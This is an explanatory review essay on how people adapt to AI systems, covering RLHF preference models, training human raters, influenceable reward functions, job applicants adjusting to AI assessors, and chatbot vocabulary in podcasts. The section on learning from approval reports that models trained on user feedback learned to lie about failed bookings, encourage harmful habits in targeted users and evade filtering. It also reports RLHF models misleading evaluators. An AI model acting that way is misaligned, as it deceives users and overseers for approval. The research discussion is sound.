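In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving task, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Coins stay in place and can be collected more than once. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal with no coins on the way, so its best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. Two segments each show three moves from this start. In one, the car drives towards the goal. In the other, it drives the opposite way and collects coins on the second and third moves.

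| | Score in the segment (partial return) | Best score still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| Away, over two coins | −1 | 43 | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 |

Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing the better segment is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the segments' scores. By partial return, the coin route is better by 2 points, so the first model predicts that people will choose it 88 percent of the time. By regret, the goal route is better by 3 points, so the second model predicts that people will choose that route 95 percent of the time.

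Now suppose people judge by regret, but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. They choose the goal route 95 percent of the time, so the algorithm infers that this segment earned 3 points more than the other. Since the two segments differ only in the coins, it would infer from this pair that each coin is worth −1.5 points to the driver, who in fact likes coins but likes reaching the goal more.

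*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm makes this mistake. The algorithm learns how good each move is compared with the best available one, rather than learning the rewards. A car that follows these values may still reach the goal on the same map, but they are a poor guide to what the driver would want on a map where the coins lie along the way.

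The two models agree when both segments start at the same point and run to the end of the task. Chatbot training mostly compares single, complete answers, so the choice of model makes little difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks.

### Three ways to change people's choices

Participants first learned how many points everything in the driving task was worth. They then compared pairs of short routes, and the researchers counted how often the participants' choices matched each preference model. Each experiment had a control group that received no intervention.

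| Intervention | People per group | Model | Control group's matching choices | Matching choices after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the hidden quantities | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
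| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All six increases were statistically significant, and the two small falls were not.

In the first experiment, the screen showed people each route's partial return or regret, but the researchers didn't tell them to use it. This was only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires knowing the person's goals, which the algorithm is supposed to learn.

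In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it, and heard whether each practice choice was correct. The researchers also changed the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", but asked people trained on partial return which path had the highest "score so far". Some of the effect may therefore come from the question instead of the training.

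The third intervention changed only the question people were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move them towards regret but had no clear effect.

To see whether training carried over, the researchers taught people in the driving task and then had them judge the routes of a spaceship trying to reach Earth, a task with different point values. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. On seven-point scales, the people taught regret reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 compared with 1.2) and rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 compared with 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a hard rule and then a second task tired these people out. The control group's choices also already matched regret 73 percent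 of the time, which left less room for improvement.

A small change of wording can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the driving task where tunnels moved the car to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the car ended up, including any good or bad luck. The question instead moved people's choices significantly towards regret, which depends only on the decisions and not on luck.

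Even when people conform to a model, the algorithm may not learn their goals. After training in partial return, people's choices fitted the model much better, but the algorithm still often failed to learn rewards that produced good driving. The likely reason is that most pairs contained two segments of three moves each. Adding the same amount to the value of every move raises both totals equally, so these pairs can't show whether a move loses or gains a point, and a car rewarded for each move has no incentive to finish. Results improved when the researchers added 50 more informative artificial comparisons, in which one segment reached the goal early.

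The experiments were also small. The statistical tests treat hundreds of choices by nine or ten people as independent, so the effects are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. A developer who didn't screen raters this way might see weaker effects.

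### Whether people's goals stayed the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express preferences and do not seek to alter their underlying goals. They address one rival explanation, that the interventions simply taught people the point values better. If so, one group's choices should have fitted both models best, but in the main experiments each group's choices generally fitted the model it had been steered towards.

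That result doesn't show that people's goals stayed the same. The researchers assigned the goals in these experiments as point values, so participants had no goals of their own at stake. The researchers also didn't measure what people valued before and after.

The best evidence for the claim comes from a survey question about whether participants agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return averaged 4.2, and those trained in regret averaged 6.3. The partial-return group therefore followed a rule they only partly accepted, much as Palm owners wrote simplified letters without thinking them better. Their choices are harmless if the algorithm interprets them by the same rule, but would be misleading if a developer later mixed them with ordinary ratings or reported them as what people prefer.

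The claim is harder to defend when people judge values instead of routes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled view on questions such as whether a reply is harmful, and form one when asked, from whatever seems relevant. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. But when a preference forms only in response to a question, changing the question can change the preference, and there may be no separate goal that stays the same.

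*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how firmly people hold such judgements. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the answers afterwards. Among the people who reported no swap, some justified the answer they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that part of the original judgement had survived.

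The claim is therefore most believable when people know what they want and only learn how to report it. Teaching someone to judge a route by its immediate outcomes probably won't change where they want to go, but teaching a rater which answers count as respectful might well change what they consider respectful. To rule this out, a developer would have to ask raters what they consider respectful before and after the training.

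### Changing the algorithm instead

The researchers' own figures are a good argument for changing the preference model. In the main training experiment, untrained people's choices matched regret 68.8 percent of the time and partial return only 53.7 percent. Switching from partial return to regret would therefore improve the match by about 15 percentage points without requiring raters to change. Training people in regret added fewer than seven points. An earlier paper, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), had already found that regret describes people's choices better, though it also proposed nudging people to conform to a chosen model.

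Partial return remains popular largely because it is simpler. To use regret, an algorithm has to estimate the best score possible from each position, and that estimate changes whenever its model of the person's goals does. Training people to follow partial return saves developers some of this work but makes the raters' sessions longer. People in the control condition finished in about half the time, although the researchers set everyone's pay to match the expected time.

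People may also choose differently when they know an AI system is learning from them, which is a problem for any preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the behaviour they thought it should have. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks whether it is safer for a robot to assume that people act literally, just pursuing their goal, or pedagogically, choosing actions that teach the robot what the goal is.

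In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a destination. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent belief that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person lowers its belief to:

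(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A robot that assumes a person is pedagogic lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was acting literally, the robot may now be certain of something false. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, taking a teacher literally, is only less certain than it could be.

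Milli and Dragan prove that this pattern holds in any task where person and robot share the same goal. Write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does, with P for pedagogic and L for literal:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second step holds because a pedagogic person adjusts their actions to help a literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The last step holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes they aren't.

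They also tested the two kinds of robot on data from 60 people who moved through a grid where some colours of tile could lose them points. Some played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the penalties slightly more accurately, though the difference could be due to chance. One reason is that people varied, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of those asked to teach.

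Training raters creates a similar risk if the algorithm assumes that everyone follows the rule. After training in the driving task, about a quarter of people's choices still didn't match the model. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover partial return and regret, but their experiment is a good reason to check how an algorithm performs with people who ignored or misunderstood the training. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach, which would change the machine to help people adapt.

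### Why a system can gain by changing its users

In all these studies, people decided who should adapt. A learning system can also end up changing people without anyone having decided that it should, if the change raises the score it learns from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. In the usual framework, a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, and let the system's actions change θ:

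- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a, which takes the world from s to s′.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to both a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original view.

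Over three steps, the better policy depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | Show a conspiracy theory every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

A system that maximises Bob's score at each step will turn him into a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement come close to this objective, because they count a user's clicks however much the user has changed. Using Bob's final judgement makes the problem worse, since changing him then raises the score even over a single step. Standard RLHF is similar, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. These comparisons are interpretations of how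 the methods work and do not measure how much they influence people.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the system can permanently switch them from one to the other. If the person's average long-run score would be higher after the switch than it could be without it, a system that maximises the score at each step and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Planning over a shorter period is not a reliable remedy, because it favours tactics such as clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and reduces the user's trust only later.

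Counting only Bob's original scores would protect him, but the same approach can fail other people. A therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while the user endorses unhealthy habits of thought may keep encouraging those habits and make it harder for the user to change their mind. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there.

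They compare eight objectives, and each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious one permits only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. Under this objective, the system should do nothing for Bob, which seems right. But it should also do nothing for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but would be glad of the nudge once she felt energetic. Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so no formula based on the scores alone can separate unwanted persuasion from welcome encouragement.

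Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person has a single "true" reward function that would settle such cases. The claim that a method leaves someone's underlying goals alone is already difficult to test. If Carroll and colleagues are right, it may also be unclear which goals count as underlying for a person like Diana.

### What happens when models learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They repeatedly collected conversations, had another language model give a thumbs up or down in the user's place, and trained the Llama model on the results.

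When simulated users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, the model learned to tell them that it had succeeded. It also learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, in users who wanted encouragement. This happened even when only 2 percent of users would reward such replies. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

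The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety training data, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful replies, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In most of these tests, the model learned which users would approve of a bad reply, rather than changing what users wanted. The test closest to Bob's case involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made these users more likely to go ahead. The simulation then gave them a good experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. Their experiments show that training on approval can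 produce manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would.

Evidence from real people is more limited. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for questions about a text and by 18.3 percent for programming. This shows that training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It doesn't show that people's goals changed, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

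*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines data closer to everyday use, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the distortion seemed to have happened, that share was still above average if it affected users' beliefs, but well below average if it affected their value judgements or actions.

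One possible explanation is that people notice a bad decision more easily than a false belief, because a decision has consequences. If so, training on these ratings would discourage some harmful influence but reward the kind users don't detect. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the study doesn't test what a model would learn from them.

A developer could look for such effects by asking newcomers to rate the same answers as long-standing users. If approval rose only among the long-standing users, they had probably changed, or the dissatisfied ones had left, rather than the answers having improved. This comparison can't show whether a change was welcome, because Bob and Diana would look the same in it. To find that out, the system would have to ask people which kinds of influence they want. Diana could tell her trainer on a good day to nudge her on bad ones, as long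 as she could cancel the instruction on any day.

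## Job applicants who present themselves differently to an AI assessor

Job applicants usually have to guess what an AI rewards, and many change how they present themselves to match their guess. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes employers using AI to score and reject CVs before a person reads them, and applicants using it to fit their CVs to the job description. Applicants who guess wrong may miss out on the job. This risk is an example of conformity pressure, which is any feature of a system that puts people at a disadvantage for not fitting its assumptions. Rejected applicants seldom learn why, whereas speakers who change their accent for a voice assistant find out at once whether it worked.

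### More analytical for an AI

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants to test whether people describe themselves differently to an AI. They expected people to stress their analytical side and play down their intuition, because people tend to think of AI as logical and unemotional.

In a pilot study, researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing website Upwork, once saying that an AI would assess the applications and once saying that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). They averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The researchers invited each freelancer to one of the two jobs but could not guarantee a random split, and fewer than a fifth of those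 invited applied. The difference may have arisen because analytical people were more willing to apply for a job where an AI would judge them.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college and randomly told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They didn't say what the task was, so nothing about it favoured either approach. These are the average answers on seven-point scales:

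| | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|
| "I would approach the task analytically" | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| "I would approach the task intuitively" | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| "The assessor puts analytical qualities first" | 5.79 | 4.19 |

Each statement summarises several questions. People who believed more strongly that the assessor valued analysis also described themselves as more analytical. Goergen and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference in how analytical people said they were. The estimate is less certain than the difference because the researchers randomly assigned the assessor but not the belief.

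### Changing what people believe about the assessor

Goergen and colleagues tested the belief directly by changing it. In a task with real consequences, people applied to join a pool of research participants. Applicants ranked four analytical and four intuitive qualities from most to least descriptive of themselves. The ranks of the analytical qualities add up to a score from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom), and 18 means an even mix.

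Four studies used this task, each with between 1,789 and 2,370 people. Three of them added another group:

| Algorithm assesses | Person assesses | Additional group |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | None |
| 18 | 20 | 20, after considering that their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong |
| 19 | 20 | 21, after giving a reason why the algorithm might focus on intuition |
| 18 | 20 | 19, when an AI assessed first and a person made the final decision |

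The figures are medians. In every study, people ranked the analytical qualities higher when the assessor was an algorithm. When they first questioned their expectations, the effect disappeared. When they had to explain why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition, the effect reversed, and they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did. The assessor was an algorithm in both cases, so the change must come from people's beliefs about how it assesses applicants.

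The reversal is less clear evidence than it looks. The instructions told people it was a "misjudgment" to think algorithms can't process intuition, then had them write about intuition just before the ranking. In a separate check, the same instructions only lowered this belief to the level of people facing a human assessor (5.05 compared with 5.01), so the belief alone can't explain why their rankings reversed instead of just matching that group's. The milder instructions, which never mentioned intuition, are a better test. They lowered the belief somewhat, and people's rankings returned to about the same level as with a human assessor.

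Applicants may therefore be conforming to a preference the AI doesn't have. Many would still play down their warmth or imagination even if an employer had programmed the AI to look for these qualities, as it could. The effect also didn't depend on how analytical people thought a research participant needed to be, so they seem to have been responding to the imagined assessor more than to the position.

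### When a small change decides who gets the job

Most of these effects are small. Goergen and colleagues report Cohen's d, which measures differences in standard deviations. It was 0.25 on Upwork, 0.44 for the analytical approach in the college experiment, and 0.30 in a study of 1,166 people drawn from a representative US sample. At 0.30, a randomly chosen person facing an AI would sound more analytical than a randomly chosen person facing a human about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The ranking studies report r instead, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.15 for the comparison between algorithm and person, equivalent to between 53 and 59 percent on the same scale.

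In three of the four ranking studies, the median score for people facing the algorithm was 18 or 19. They moved only from a slight preference for intuition to a roughly even mix of intuition and logic.

In a study by Goergen and colleagues, 1,138 people described their approach to tasks in two surveys at least four days apart. In the first survey, they averaged 5.42 out of 7 for analytical approach when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when the assessor was human and 5.85 when it was an AI. They adjusted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. Even a small change can decide the result for an applicant close to a cut-off. The study treats the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth, though they are also self-reported.

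The researchers then supposed that an employer wanted people who scored above 6. In that case, 27 percent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. The researchers chose this cut-off themselves, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Answers vary from day to day, so some people would probably cross any cut-off between two surveys even with the same assessor, and not all of the 27 percent is due to the AI.

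If everyone exaggerated equally, an employer that wanted the ten most analytical applicants would still get the right ten. The ranking changes only because some people adjust more than others. In the representative sample, younger people adjusted more. Knowledge of AI and everyday use of it made no significant difference, so general training in AI may not prevent the effect.

### Workers whose captions an AI grades

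People may also work differently when they expect an AI to grade their work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told half the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other half that a human would. Each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent earned a dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9, regardless of which grader the worker had expected.

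| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that workers judged by AI produce more, but of lower quality for a given length. The increase in output is clear, but the finding on quality depends on whether one adjusts for length. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it, while the students gave them slightly higher grades. Both rated those captions worse, by about 12 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, only after the researchers adjusted for length. But writing longer captions was part of how people responded to the AI. An employer would receive those longer captions, which the students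 thought were at least as good.

The workers also seem to have misjudged their graders. An extra 100 characters raised the grade by about 1 point when students did the grading and by only half a point when ChatGPT did, yet the workers wrote less for the students. Almog and colleagues suspect that the workers expected humans to prefer something short and polished. Like the applicants who stressed their analytical side, they were adapting to their own assumptions about the assessor.

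Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them pasted text about twice as often, which suggests more help from outside tools, including chatbots. Pasted captions tended to get higher grades from the students, so pasting doesn't explain the lower quality. Workers may have cared less about impressing software, since those who expected a human grader said they would be happier to get a high score (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09).

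Employers have a strong reason to accept some loss of quality. Grading the captions with ChatGPT cost the researchers $11.67, plus a day of programming and running the script. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

### Who pays when the standard rises

Employers can also adapt to applicants by asking for more when they expect people to exaggerate. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a formal model of this contest. The term refers to people changing what a decision rule can measure about them to get a better result.

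Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use the model to work out what this costs the people being judged. A person has features x, such as the contents of an application, and is either qualified (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The employer's rule f gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Changing features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), and the person chooses the x′ that makes this as large as possible:

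f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected makes the change when it costs less than 1. The change affects only how the applicant appears, unlike practice that makes them better at the job.

An employer can keep out unqualified people who polish their applications by raising the pass mark, but some qualified people then have to polish theirs too. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could be accepted:

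social burden = average of [the smallest c(x, x′) for which f(x′) = 1] among people with y = 1

Suppose an AI scores job applications, and everyone whose honest application would score at least 50 is qualified. In each of two groups of seven applicants, the honest scores are 45, 47, 49, 50, 53, 54 and 60. Raising a score by one point takes an hour of work in group A and two hours in group B, whose members are writing in a second language. Applicants will do the work if it takes less than ten hours.

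| Pass mark | Wrong decisions out of 14 | Social burden, group A | Social burden, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| 54 | 3 | 1.25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 57 | 2 | 3.5 hours | 7 hours |

With a pass mark of 57, for example, the four qualified people in group A need 7, 4, 3 and 0 hours of work, an average of 3.5. This is the most accurate pass mark, but both of its mistakes favour group A. An unqualified person in group A with an honest score of 49 gets in after eight hours of work, while a qualified person in group B with a score of 50 would need 14 hours and gives up. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) finds the same pattern in a more general model. When adapting takes one group more effort, the assessor's best single rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged one.

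Milli and colleagues prove that an employer can't avoid this trade-off under fairly broad assumptions about costs. Any rule that is more accurate than the best rule for people who don't adapt also creates a higher social burden. If group B's costs are κ times group A's, and the qualified people in both groups start with the same features, the gap between their burdens is:

(κ − 1) × group A's burden

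In the example κ is 2, so the gap equals group A's burden, and it widens whenever the employer raises the pass mark.

Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against this burden, which will often mean a pass mark in between. Here, a mark of 54 looks much fairer than 57. It leads to one more wrong decision, but every qualified person passes, and the burden on both groups falls by almost two-thirds.

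Helping the disadvantaged group can lead the employer to raise the standard for everyone. If free coaching cut group B's work to one hour per point, the employer could raise the pass mark to 59 and make no mistakes. Each group would then need five hours of work, which is less than before for group B but more for group A. Hu and colleagues show that in some cases such help leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the assessor. AI writing tools may have a similar effect, since they make it easier to polish an application, especially in a second language, but also give employers a reason to expect more polish.

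The model leaves out a further problem, which is that real applicants have to guess the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that work on strategic classification generally assumed that people know the rule exactly, but Goergen and colleagues' participants didn't know it. Someone who spends five hours making an application sound more analytical, for an AI that ignores this, gains nothing from the effort. The social burden doesn't include those five hours because it counts only the least effort needed to be accepted, so it understates what applicants lose by guessing.

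### What employers should tell applicants

Applicants can adapt to an AI only if they know or suspect that one will assess them, and more laws now require employers to tell them. Since January 2026, employers in Ontario with at least 25 employees have had to say in job postings whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings that mention AI rose from 9 percent in October 2025 to 28 percent in May 2026.

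Illinois has also required employers to notify applicants since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require a notice before use and a disclosure after an unfavourable decision, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* explains that Connecticut's notice requirement covers tools that employers start using on or after 1 October 2027. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, including AI used in employment, until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

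These laws could cause the effect that Goergen and colleagues found. In their experiments, just telling people that an AI would assess them changed their answers. The researchers warn that transparency might add a new bias to hiring, and suggest either correcting people's beliefs or adapting the laws.

Keeping the use of AI secret would not solve the problem, however, because applicants guess anyway. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not said who or what would assess them, but their average guess was 4.69 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the link was very weak (a correlation of 0.12). Giving no notice is hardly fairer, because the applicants who adapt are then those who happen to suspect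 an AI.

Applicants also need to know about the AI so that they can challenge its decisions. Someone who doesn't know that software rejected them can't ask a person to look again or point out that the software misread their CV. Moore & Van Allen describe the Connecticut and Colorado laws as emphasising notice, explanations of unfavourable decisions, correction of errors and human review. These rights matter more than the small distortion that a notice causes in how applicants present themselves, especially since employers can reduce that distortion by telling applicants more.

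A notice that says only "we use AI" is the worst kind, because it prompts applicants to adapt without telling them enough to do so sensibly. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the state proposed in May that notices include how the employer uses the AI and what kinds of data it considers. Illinois withdrew the proposal within weeks, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Employers there still have to give notice, but it is unclear what the notice must contain.

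The obvious objection to telling applicants more about the criteria is that they would adapt to them. How much this matters depends on what the employer measures. If the AI scores people on whether they call themselves analytical, publishing that criterion makes it useless, though applicants' guesswork has already made it unreliable. If the AI scores a sample of the work itself, applicants who know the criteria can mostly improve their scores only by doing the work better. Employers should probably look for better criteria if publishing the current ones would make them useless.

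Many notices in Ontario also say that humans make the final decision. In the ranking studies, a similar statement reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling applicants this is sensible if a person reads the applications, but misleading if that person approves whatever the AI recommends.

So far, notices don't seem to have put applicants off. Outside the technology sector, Ontario postings that mentioned AI received about as many applications in 2026 as those that didn't. Job seekers may not have noticed the mentions, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Those who did may have applied anyway because someone who needs a job can't easily refuse the assessment.

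### When people accept an AI's description of themselves

The 12 studies measured how people presented themselves while applying, so they don't show De Bellis's much stronger claim, in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". An applicant who exaggerates for an afternoon may think of themselves exactly as before. If many applicants exaggerated in the same way, employers would see less variety than there really is, even if the applicants themselves hadn't changed.

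*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), a study outside hiring, gives some evidence about how people see themselves. It tested software that describes how a person communicates, so that an AI agent could write messages on their behalf. For each of twenty people at one large organisation, an OpenAI model read 90 days of work chats and meeting transcripts, then scored 92 statements about the person, such as "I always have a lot to say", from 1 to 5. The participants scored themselves on the same statements, then compared the two sets of scores and read the excerpts on which the AI had based its own.

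The researchers sorted 411 of these comparisons, each covering one trait, by what the person decided:

| Decision | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI from the start | 141 (34%) |
| Kept their own score and rejected the AI's | 142 (35%) |
| Settled on something in between | 42 (10%) |
| Changed their score to match the AI's | 31 (8%) |
| No clear decision | 55 (13%) |

People moved towards the AI's description in about 18 percent of cases and rejected it in about twice as many. The researchers think they may have misclassified 5 to 10 cases in each category. Many of those who moved had a good reason. One had said they didn't often make colleagues laugh, and then read examples of themselves doing so. This person learned from evidence, and a frank colleague could have taught them the same thing.

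Other changes are harder to judge because the AI tended to flatter. On average, it rated people 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves for preciseness, which includes structure and thoughtfulness. After seeing examples of their own structured messages, one participant decided that "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". They may have been right, but people may also accept a correction more readily when it flatters them.

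The AI could also mistake how people adapted to work for their character, because it saw only their behavior at work, where they had already adjusted to what colleagues and managers expected. One participant it rated as structured said this was "not really who I am" but how they wanted to come across. Someone less sure of themselves might have accepted the rating and come to see a style they had adopted for work as their own.

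This was a single two-hour session, so it can't show whether the new self-ratings lasted. Unlike most job applicants, the participants could also read the evidence behind each score and reject the score without losing anything.

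## Chatbot vocabulary and style in people's own speech and writing

Job applicants who try to sound analytical are adapting to one assessor, and may stop once they have applied. Chatbots could have a longer-lasting effect if people pick up their words and style and then use them with each other. If enough people picked up the same ones, this could lead to homogenisation, meaning less variety in how people write, speak or present themselves. A text full of words that chatbots use often shows that a person has changed only if they wrote it without help. A chatbot may instead have written the text or edited the person's draft.

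### ChatGPT's favourite words in unscripted podcasts

Speech largely avoids this difficulty because people can't paste text into a conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 version of the study covers 824,634 English-language episodes totalling 737,083 hours. To leave out scripted talk, the researchers kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns and a program trained on human ratings classified the speech as spontaneous.

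They identified the favourite words by having GPT models edit scientific abstracts written without ChatGPT, then counting how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing. A word's score is:

score = ln(odds that an edited abstract contains the word) − ln(odds that an original contains it)

If a share p of abstracts contains a word, the word's odds are p / (1 − p). A word found in 1 percent of originals and 10 percent of edited versions scores about 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing raised its odds more than 50-fold.

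People might have started saying "delve" more often after November 2022 even if ChatGPT had not been released that month, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without it. For each favourite word, they found 100 other words whose use had followed a similar path over the previous six years, then calculated the weighted mix that matched it best. They left out words that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids, and the 20 words closest in meaning to the favourite word, because people might have replaced those with it.

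In a simplified example, "delve" appears in 2 percent of episodes before the release. Two comparison words appear in 1 percent and 3 percent, and their average tracks "delve" closely. After the release, the comparison words rise to 1.2 and 3.2 percent, so the estimate for "delve" is 2.2 percent. If "delve" has reached 3.3 percent, it is 50 percent above the estimate.

These are the real differences between the use of "delve" and its estimate:

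| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

To test whether chance could explain the rise, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words. None differed from its estimate as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7 percent below its estimate.

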